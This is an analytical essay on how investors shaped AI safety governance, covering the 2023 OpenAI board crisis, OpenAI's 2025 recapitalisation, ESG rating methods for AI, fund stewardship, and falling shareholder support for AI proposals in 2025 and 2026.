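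On Saturday, Fortune (2023) was already describing a pressure campaign by angry investors. Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, was talking to Microsoft about reinstating Altman, and the investment firm Tiger Global joined them. Thrive had strong leverage because it was about to lead the $86bn share sale. NDTV reported that Thrive had not yet wired the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did. This put more pressure on the staff than on the company, since employees would be selling some of their own stock in the sale. Altman told investors that he would want a new board and governance structure if he came back, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*.

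Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had made part of its investment in cloud credits. Press reports that weekend mentioned that Microsoft could threaten to withhold these credits, but there is no public evidence that it did so.

The investors hoped on Sunday that the directors would back down. Instead the directors offered Altman's job to several Silicon Valley executives and chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, to run a new AI lab. Mathews (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that this was shrewd for Microsoft but could leave the other investors with worthless stakes. Many of them had invested the previous April at a valuation of $29bn, for a share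 of the profits and no control. They needed OpenAI to survive, while Microsoft could do well even if the staff moved to its new lab.

By Monday most of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Microsoft was willing to see him return if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Thrive was pressing ahead with the share sale on the assumption that Altman would return. Vinod Khosla, the co-founder of Khosla Ventures, predicted "a multi-month legal battle" if the director Adam D'Angelo refused to give way.

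Some investors were taking legal advice, but law professors told Reuters that the investors had little legal basis for a suit. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said any suit would be a "weak case", because the law gives boards wide freedom to make business decisions, including bad ones. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought employees had more leverage over the board than the venture firms did.

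The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, notes that Altman still faced an internal investigation into his conduct. Best of AI reported that the share sale soon resumed, with Thrive's group due to buy up to $1bn of stock. Microsoft suggested 14 people for the new board but did not get to choose its members. Only one of the 14, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined, some time later.

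The staff's threat to resign was probably decisive, and investors had strengthened it. The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go if he didn't return. It's hard to say how much the money mattered, because many employees may well have signed the letter anyway, out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had behaved.

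### What Microsoft's share price did

The news came out about half an hour before the stock market closed on Friday. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day, then rose about 2.1% on Monday to a record close. The S&P 500 gained about 0.1% and 0.7% on the same days. If Microsoft's stock normally moves one for one with the index (β = 1, α = 0), its abnormal returns were roughly −1.8% on Friday and +1.3% on Monday.

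Friday's fall took nearly $50bn off Microsoft's value, more than three times what it had invested in OpenAI. But Microsoft's shares often moved by more than 1% in a day that year, and some of Friday's fall may have come before the news. Monday's gain followed the announcement that Altman would join Microsoft. Traders may have been relieved that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's people even if they left OpenAI. By Wednesday's close, after Altman's return, the shares were slightly above their level before the firing. These price changes don't distinguish concern about safety from concern about losing a key supplier.

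### Whether safety was the reason

The directors who removed Altman have mostly cited a lack of trust in him. Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. She said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those directors, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Shear said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

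Safety was still at issue, because directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them cannot check whether a product is safe. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She testified that she believed this was untrue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

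Microsoft had a different understanding. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). *Why Sam Altman was fired* summarises the rest of the email as an account of fights over computing resources, bruised egos and an ill-equipped board. Scott was still piecing together what had happened, within two days of the firing, and Microsoft wanted Altman back.

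Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman in 2023.

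The board removed a successful chief executive without explaining why, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Investors in almost any company would have tried to reverse that, so their response is poor evidence of how they view safety. The board had not delayed a model or given up any revenue, so investors had no restraint to reward or punish.

Microsoft's second condition, which was meant to ensure that the board could not cause such an upheaval again, is more informative. A board that can remove the chief executive without investors' consent can also do so to stop a dangerous product. Microsoft might have accepted a well-explained decision about safety, but the change it asked for would have made that kind of decision harder too.

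### Money tied to a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn. The investors' money would convert into ordinary shares, with no cap on profits, once OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. If it didn't, the money would become debt, according to The Fletcher School. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* puts the deadline for the change at two years, after which OpenAI would have to repay the investors.

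This conversion right protected the investors whether or not OpenAI restructured. It also made OpenAI's structure a financial problem, because repaying $6.6bn would have been very hard for a company still losing money. Sacra's simple method, which again ignores dilution, gives the earliest investors 157 times their money at the new valuation, so the cap might now cost them a lot.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, added a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a round of up to $40bn that valued OpenAI at $300bn, but the total could fall to $20bn if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

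The conditions show that investors disliked the existing terms, but not which part they disliked most. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. If he was right, investors valued OpenAI less because its board might one day put the mission ahead of their returns. But they also had other reasons to want a change. Ordinary shares are easier to value and sell than capped claims on profit, and investors would want them before any stock market listing.

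OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, largely met investors' wishes. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both had authority because they supervise charities on the public's behalf.

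Outside critics made a similar case in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued that OpenAI's founders had deliberately chosen a nonprofit with a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation (OpenAI, 2025).

SoftBank completed its investment that December, after OpenAI had removed the profit cap but left the nonprofit in control. This is some of the best evidence of what investors would insist on. They apparently accepted the nonprofit's control over safety once they had uncapped shares, though they may also have expected the nonprofit to use that control rarely.

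### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation got 26% of the shares, worth about $130bn, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. All now held the same type of ordinary stock. An early investor whose $10m stake grew to $1.5bn or $15bn would keep all of it.

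Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until AGI was verified or until 2030, whichever came first.

The table compares the terms, largely following Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

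| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | 100 times for the first investors | Not mentioned, but OpenAI later confirmed its removal | None |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company through its board | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; can stop releases |
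| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30bn | 26%, about $130bn, plus a warrant |

It's hard to tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because that depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the old terms, the nonprofit received little until the other holders reached their caps, and everything after that. Suppose, for illustration, that those caps totaled $1,000bn. If OpenAI paid out $1,200bn, the nonprofit would get $200bn under the old terms and $312bn from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $2,000bn, it would get $1,000bn under the old terms and $520bn under the new ones. The break-even point is about $1,350bn (1,000 ÷ 0.74), so the new terms are better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders imagined when they designed the cap.

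The warrant complicates this comparison. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200bn, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford.

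The attorneys general agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments on safety. The main ones appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
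- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend the corporation's board meetings. Within a year a second director must also sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its own rights.

Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders also gained the power to remove directors of the corporation by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74), which they cannot reach without Microsoft. That percentage will fall if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks.

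### Did investors dismantle a safety constraint?

Critics can point out that the mission outranked profit in everything OpenAI did in 2019, but now does so only for safety and security. Not For Private Gain notes that this leaves out subjects such as lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market, but the new terms ended that exclusion. Investors had little to do with preserving the safety powers that remain. They set the deadlines for restructuring, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and state officials made OpenAI preserve some of that control.

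Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further and calls the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory". He sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board did try to impose its authority in November 2023, but its quick defeat does little to support the case for nonprofit control.

That defeat is also the best argument for the other side. The old board had very broad powers on paper, but its most important decision lasted less than a week. The old structure also did not stop OpenAI from dissolving its AGI Readiness Team, which worked on the risks of AGI, in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. A committee that can stop one release without firing anyone has a more practical power than a board whose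 strongest power is to remove the chief executive.

Defenders also say the company needed ordinary shares to raise enough money. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents the change as a simpler structure that lets the company keep advancing AI while the nonprofit remains in charge. Delaware senator Chris Coons also welcomed the flexibility it gave OpenAI to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). But the old terms were not unworkable, since Microsoft put in about $13bn under them and Thrive was ready to buy shares at an $86bn valuation. They became a serious obstacle when OpenAI wanted tens of billions more from investors who could demand better terms.

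The new committee has a written power to halt releases, but it still has weaknesses. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so mostly the same people supervised the business and ran it. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's full powers. The law requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, but the Foundation itself has a lot to lose from a delay. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $13bn, and its warrant pays only if the share price rises enormously.

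On balance, investors weakened a safety constraint, though the part they most clearly insisted on removing was the limit on their profits. They then accepted that a nonprofit could stop a release at a company valued at about $500bn. This is evidence that such a power does not necessarily deter investors, at least before anyone has used it to hold back a valuable product. Investors had also accepted the nonprofit's control in 2019, but Microsoft asked for changes within days of the board using it.

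## How ESG raters and large funds began to assess AI governance

OpenAI's largest investors could bargain over its structure, but a pension fund has to accept a listed company's existing structure when it buys shares. A fund that owns thousands of companies also can't investigate each one, so many funds buy ESG ratings. Some also publish guidelines or join other investors to press companies for changes. Raters and funds developed these tools for subjects such as pollution, pay and data breaches, and have only recently begun to ask about AI.

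### How MSCI builds a rating

MSCI, an American index and data company, rates roughly 9,000 companies and other issuers. It first chooses the issues that matter financially in each industry from a list of 33 "key issues" (MSCI, 2024), such as carbon emissions, labor management and privacy. It picks two to seven environmental and social issues for each sub-industry, according to Reccessary, and adds governance, which applies to every company.

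MSCI's method gives each issue a weight, typically 5–30% of the total (MSCI, 2020). The weight depends partly on how soon MSCI expects the issue to affect companies' finances, so a danger several years away counts for less. Governance has made up at least 33% of every rating since November 2020, according to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026).

MSCI then scores the company from 0 to 10 on its exposure to each issue, meaning how much risk its business brings, and on how well it manages that risk. The two combine as follows:

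key issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

Under MSCI's method, a company with a riskier business needs better management to get the same score. Exposure below 2 counts as 2, and the result stays between 0 and 10. For privacy, exposure depends on how much personal data the company's businesses handle, and on the data laws and breaches in the countries where it operates. The management score covers practices such as staff training, security audits and limits on data collection, and MSCI deducts up to 5 points for controversies.

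Finally, MSCI takes the weighted average of the scores, compares it with those of industry peers and converts the result into a letter from AAA to CCC. A software company and an oil company can both get an A if each is somewhat better than its rivals. Because of this comparison, companies don't get a lower rating for testing their AI models badly if everyone else in their industry does too.

### Where AI enters the ratings

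None of MSCI's 33 key issues is about AI, and the major revision of March 2026 didn't add one. The main privacy practices that MSCI listed in 2024 don't mention AI either. AI can still affect a rating indirectly. A chatbot that leaked customers' data would be a privacy matter, and a faulty AI product might count under product safety. But a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon has nothing to do with privacy, and would probably affect the product safety score only after something had gone wrong.

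Sustainalytics, a rater owned by the investment research firm Morningstar, measures the risk that remains after a company has managed what it can. A lower score is better, and scores are meant to be comparable across industries. In 2024 it widened its privacy issue to include cybersecurity but did not create an issue for AI. According to Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating*, it also stopped giving every company the same corporate governance exposure score of 9.0 that year.

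ISS rates companies on some indicators that apply to all companies and others specific to an industry. It gives extra weight to an industry's key issues and sets a threshold for "Prime" status that varies by industry, according to ISS STOXX's *Methodology Corporate Rating*. AI is not one of the rating's main areas, so a question about it would have to be an indicator under a heading such as product responsibility or business ethics. ISS uses about a hundred indicators for each company, so each carries little weight.

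S&P Global has gone furthest in assessing AI governance. It rates companies using a long questionnaire, the Corporate Sustainability Assessment, which includes a question for all industries called "Responsible artificial intelligence policy". S&P Global's *AI adoption is soaring but few companies are measuring its impact* notes that a company's AI rules can be a separate policy or part of its cybersecurity or privacy rules. Supermarkets and developers of frontier models get the same question, although a bad policy at a developer could do far more damage.

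### How far a poor AI score can move a rating

MSCI's *ESG Ratings model update* includes an example that can be used to estimate the effect. An invented company gets 9.0 for its privacy practices and loses 1.3 for controversies, leaving a management score of 7.7. Its exposure is 8.5, so its privacy score is 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2.

Suppose an AI indicator made up 7.5% of the practices score, and the company got 0 on it instead of 10. Its practices and privacy scores would each fall by 0.75. If privacy made up 20% of the whole rating, the weighted average would fall by 0.15.

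Comparison with peers magnifies the fall. If the industry's benchmark scores run from 3 to 7, MSCI stretches that range to 0 to 10, which multiplies the fall by 2.5. Each of the seven letter ratings covers about 1.43 points on the final scale. The table compares this case with two larger shocks, using the same assumed weights and benchmarks.

| What happens | Change in issue score | Change in weighted average | Change after peer comparison | Effect on the letter |
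|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company gets 0 instead of 10 on one AI indicator | −0.75 | −0.15 | −0.38 | Usually none |
| AI becomes a separate issue and the company scores 5 points lower on it | −5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | Falls by one or two |
| A scandal brings the largest privacy deduction | −5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | Falls by one or two |

Roughly three in four companies would keep their letter rating even if they failed the AI indicator completely, assuming that scores are spread evenly within each letter. Some academics have argued that companies instead bunch near the thresholds between letters, which they say shows the influence of MSCI's rating committee. MSCI (2026) replied that its current ratings show no systematic bunching and that its process follows rules. In 2026 MSCI also added a buffer of 0.1 points around each threshold, which makes small changes in score matter a little less.

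S&P's arithmetic is simpler. If its AI question made up 1% of the total score (again an assumed figure), a company with no AI policy could gain at most one point out of 100 by writing a perfect one. S&P Global's *How to access and interpret your CSA results* explains that companies can look up this "potential impact", so they can see which answers are worth improving.

By the same arithmetic, restraint seems to add very little to a company's score. If a company discovers that its AI product has been leaking personal data and withdraws the product for three months, the leak can lower its score by several points, but the withdrawal adds none unless the company also changes a practice that MSCI scores. Because MSCI weights exposure by revenue, giving up a whole line of business could reduce the company's exposure, but a short pause would hardly affect it.

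A quick response to an incident could still help a little. MSCI (2025) announced that controversies would count for less once they had concluded, or if the company was only indirectly involved. A company that fixes a problem and settles the resulting claims may therefore recover its score sooner.

### Why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six firms, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 0.54 means that one rater's scores explain only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from the big agencies have correlations above 0.9.

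Raters agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 on social issues and 0.53 on environmental ones. The researchers attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that raters used different indicators for the same subject. Another 38% came from scope, because raters covered different subjects, and only 6% came from raters weighting subjects differently.

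The two larger problems, scope and measurement, are both likely to affect ratings of AI governance. Raters don't agree on scope, since S&P has an AI question for every company and MSCI has no AI issue at all. Even if every rater covered AI, they could still measure it differently. One might check whether a company has a policy, another might count incidents, and another might ask for independent tests of its models. A company with an excellent policy and several serious incidents would do well with the first and badly with the second. Agreeing on how much weight to give AI would do little to resolve these differences.

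The six raters did agree closely on easily checked facts, such as whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business. They would probably also agree on whether a company has published AI principles, but publishing principles is weak evidence that its models are safe. Raters may find it harder to agree on the questions that matter most for safety, because those need expert judgement.

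The data in *Aggregate Confusion* come mainly from 2014, so the exact correlations may have changed. But if raters still disagree this much, an investor who wants to reward a careful AI company will reach different conclusions depending on which rating they buy. The disagreement would also weaken any effect of ratings on the company's share price.

### What funds and proxy advisers ask for

Most large investors want to own AI companies, whatever they think of the risks. In a survey of 800 institutions cited in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), 96% said they were actively investing in AI. Investors seldom object to companies developing or using AI, and their demands are mostly about how companies do it.

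Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares in 2024. It published guidance on AI in August 2023. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, set out what the fund expects:

- Boards are accountable for AI, oversee the company's policies on it and have enough expertise for the risks involved.
- Companies can explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and they give auditors or regulators the information needed to verify this.
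- Companies assess what would happen if a system failed, and have their systems and risk management independently verified and regularly audited.
- Systems that could pose particularly severe risks get additional controls.

The fund also supports comprehensive regulation of AI, saying that a long-term, diversified investor would benefit from it. This fits the earlier argument about diversified owners. But the fund doesn't ask any company to delay a model. It wants boards to balance "competitive deployment of new technology against potential risks", and lets them decide how. Its demand for "additional controls" comes closest to asking for restraint, but a company could add these without giving up any revenue.

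A year after the guidance came out, Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, said companies still had a lot to learn, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). Morgan Stanley's *AI Governance Report 2026* (2026) used ISS data to find that, by June 2026, about two-thirds of S&P 500 companies had at least one non-executive director with AI skills, and 24% had three or more. The fund may have contributed to this, but companies also had many commercial reasons to recruit such directors. In his foreword to MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance*, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors warns that expertise is useful only if it improves the board's oversight and decisions.

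Glass Lewis added a policy on AI oversight to its 2025 voting guidelines. It expects companies that develop or use AI to consider adopting strong internal frameworks, and it expects boards to deal with material risks. If nothing has gone wrong, it generally won't recommend votes against directors because of their AI oversight or disclosure. If poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders, it examines how the board responded and may recommend votes against the directors responsible.

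Under this policy, Glass Lewis would not oppose directors for approving a reckless release that happened not to harm shareholders, even if it harmed people outside the company. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) observes that investors expect more oversight of AI but let boards decide how to organise it. The policy may soon change, because Glass Lewis plans to stop offering a single standard voting policy in 2027.

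ISS had no comparable policy on AI oversight in its 2025 US voting guidelines, but it could still oppose directors under a general rule about serious failures of risk oversight. ISS-Corporate, a sister company that sells governance services to companies, takes more interest in the subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* finds that companies know they need strong frameworks but are at an early stage of putting them in place.

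### Joint pressure on technology companies

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has published more about its results than these individual investors have. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental impact, started the coalition in 2022 with 32 investors. By November 2025 the coalition had 64, with $11.3 trillion under management. Small groups of these investors write to technology companies and ask for meetings.

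At first the coalition asked only that companies publish a set of ethical AI principles. In its second phase, since 2024, it has also asked for strong oversight of AI, evidence that companies apply the principles to their products, and assessments of AI's impact on human rights. It reports its results in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025):

| Measure | Result |
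|---|---|
| Companies publishing their first AI principles, 2022–24 | 19 of 44 approached |
| Companies responding in some way since 2022 | 52 of 76 |
| Companies agreeing to a meeting | 31 of 76 |
| The five largest technology companies actively engaging in late 2025 | 1 (Microsoft) |

Some of the companies behind the 19 new sets of principles would surely have published them without the campaign, which began only two months before the launch of ChatGPT gave every technology company a reason to say something about AI. Among 100 companies that the Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with principles doubled from 15 to 30 between its 2021 edition and early 2023. The Alliance describes the link with its campaign as a correlation, though it adds that some companies privately credited the investors with prompting or speeding up their decision.

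Among companies with AI principles, the share whose principles mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, although the number rose because many more companies had principles. Companies also published little about whether they assessed AI's effects on human rights. Sustainable Investor reports that the Alliance found the same gap in a later study of 200 technology firms.

The coalition has had the least success with the companies that matter most for advanced AI. The largest companies can apparently ignore requests from investors who don't intend to sell their shares. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta all had poor records of engaging with the coalition, and Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, were also unresponsive. Some companies argued that AI systems for end users weren't central to their business, even when they made the chips those systems ran on. Netflix did not respond either, although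 an AI proposal there had come fairly close to a majority in 2024.

### What a laboratory scorecard adds

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade leading AI developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel looks at whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if a test found one. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems at least as capable as humans.

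Those grades depend heavily on whether the scale is absolute or relative. If MSCI applied its usual comparison with peers to the same evidence, a C+ could become an AAA. An investor choosing between AI developers may find the relative grade more useful, while one who owns the whole market needs to know that the experts think even the best developer is not very good.

Meta is a convenient company to compare the methods on, because it has listed shares and the Institute also grades it.

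| Assessment | What it covers at Meta | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI's privacy and governance scores | Large amounts of personal data, an advertising business, privacy controversies, the founder's control of votes | Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities |
| S&P's AI question | Published AI policies | Whether the policies change what Meta releases |
| The investors' coalition | AI principles, oversight, human rights assessments; a poor record of engagement | Risks from the most capable models |
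| AI Safety Index | Testing, safety frameworks and plans for advanced AI; a D overall in both 2025 editions | What any of this would cost shareholders |

Meta's Frontier AI Framework illustrates the difference. In it, Meta commits not to release a model with a "high" risk of enabling a serious attack until it has reduced the risk, and to stop development if the risk is "critical". This promise of restraint would not fit any of the privacy practices that MSCI lists. S&P might give credit for it as a published policy, but its question is poorly suited to judging whether the thresholds are appropriate. The index's experts can judge that, and they gave Meta a low grade overall.

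The index also has weaknesses as information for investors. Its grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, and other experts might weigh the same evidence differently. It covers only a handful of companies, several of them private. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a sceptical fund manager may suspect that it chose its questions with that in mind. Nobody has shown that a low grade predicts lawsuits, lost customers or a falling share price. MSCI does design its ratings with those outcomes in mind, though they contain little about AI.

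### Policies on paper

Critics of ESG ratings often complain that companies can earn a good score by writing policies. Ratings of AI governance are open to this criticism because S&P's main question is about a policy. *Responsible AI Data Points* (2026) describes similar measures that Just Intelligence, which tracks large American companies, plans to include in its 2027 rankings. One is whether a company has a policy for preventing harm, and all the data will come from what companies publish. Fowler (2026) argues in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that companies have adopted such policies faster than they have acted on them.

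Raters have also moved towards public evidence in general. Sustainalytics stopped collecting non-public information from companies on 1 July 2025, as *Improving Transparency for Investors* (Ellis and Ciumau, 2025) announced. S&P proposed the same change for its AI question in 2026, according to Anthesis' *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment*. Anyone can check a public document, which makes the ratings harder to manipulate in private. But a company that keeps the results of careful tests confidential gets no credit for them.

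Published policies can be a poor guide to how a company behaves. Nintendo does poorly on the World Benchmarking Alliance's measures because it has no standalone AI policy. A company that published a page of principles and put AI into every product would do better. Yet Nintendo has publicly avoided using new generative AI tools to design its games, citing quality, privacy and intellectual property. Its caution has more to do with its brand than with safety, but it is still choosing to limit its use of AI.

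Some companies publish evidence of what they do in practice. The German software company SAP requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. SAP declines projects that don't meet its standards. The number of projects it has declined and the revenue it gave up would be much better evidence of restraint than the policy.

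The raters' usual reply is that critics misunderstand what a rating is for. MSCI defines the risks it rates as issues that "may result in financial losses or benefits to the company", so it doesn't claim to measure how much good or harm a company does. This is a fair answer to the complaint that MSCI ignores harm to society, but a weaker one to the complaint about policies, because a policy that nobody follows also gives a company little protection against lawsuits and recalls. S&P Global (2026) says that its scores cover both the financial risks to a company and the company's effects on society and the environment, so it can't give the same reply.

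In December 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed rules to address general concerns about the opacity, reliability and independence of ESG raters, according to Global Relay's *FCA consults on ESG ratings regime*. Such rules could make it easier to see how a rater treats AI, but they wouldn't make raters agree.

### The campaign against ESG

Since about 2021, US Republican politicians have campaigned against ESG investing, which they say puts political aims ahead of returns. Texas restricted state business with financial firms that boycott energy companies, and Florida told its public funds to invest on financial grounds alone. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and joint climate initiatives to reduce coal production.

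According to Morningstar, investors withdrew about $13bn in 2023 and nearly $20bn in 2024 from American funds sold as sustainable. Politics was only part of the reason, since many of these funds had also performed poorly when interest rates rose. MSCI's *Sustainability and Climate In Focus* claims that climate investment hasn't slowed even though political support has fractured, but MSCI sells products to climate investors.

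The campaign has probably made joint action on AI legally riskier for American fund managers. Only one of the four investors leading the Alliance's coalition, Boston Common Asset Management, is based in the United States. The coalition still doubled its investor membership, so demand outside America seems to have held up. The campaign has probably also given raters and funds more reason to describe AI governance as a financial risk, because laws like Florida's still allow that. For example, a fund can more safely ask whether an AI model might expose its maker to lawsuits than whether the model might harm the public.

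Some large investors are relying less on ratings. Since 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management has used large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio, looking for public information that data vendors typically don't supply. According to RTÉ, the fund says it has several times sold shares before other investors reacted to a problem, and gives forced labour, corruption and fraud as examples. The fund could use the same tools to look for reports of AI accidents or broken safety commitments, but not to find tests that a developer had never published.

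## Falling support and the SEC's retreat, 2025 and 2026

During 2025 and 2026, funds published more about what they expected from companies on AI, but shareholders gave less support to AI proposals. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, AI proposals won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

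Most AI proposals go to these three companies, and a count of the whole US market gives a similar result. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports that average support for AI proposals was 7.8% in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Of the 18 proposals shareholders filed, 13 went to a vote.

Over the same period the SEC gave up its role as referee and moved to abolish Rule 14a-8 altogether.

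### What shareholders asked for in 2026

The most popular AI proposal asked Amazon to report on how its data centres and AI would affect its targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It won 18.4% of the vote. Similar proposals won 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks to their operations, their finances and "public welfare" from unethical or improper use of outside data to train AI. Arjuna and Open MIC had named the same three kinds of risk in their 2024 misinformation proposals. The data-sourcing proposal won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta.

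*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists two more requests for AI reports. Vancity Investment Management's request, on misinformation, won 9.3% of the vote, and Inspire Investing's, on AI development's water use, won 1.5%. At Meta, a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots won 6.6%.

Proposals to change who oversees AI did badly again. SHARE, the Canadian group that had reached the agreement with UnitedHealth, asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter. Alphabet's board replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors may have thought audit committees already had too much to do.

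Glass Lewis reports that a proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001% of the vote, which is so low that the decimal point may be misplaced. Even the least popular proposal at Alphabet, on "viewpoint diversity", won 0.16%.

An AI proposal at Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, also went to a vote in this period and won about 14%. The proponent estimated its support among independent holders at 26.7%. If every share voted, this implies that the proponent attributed about 48% of the votes to insiders (1 − 14 ÷ 26.7).

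The 2026 ballots at Alphabet and Meta included no proposal for the company to delay or withhold a model, or to report on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

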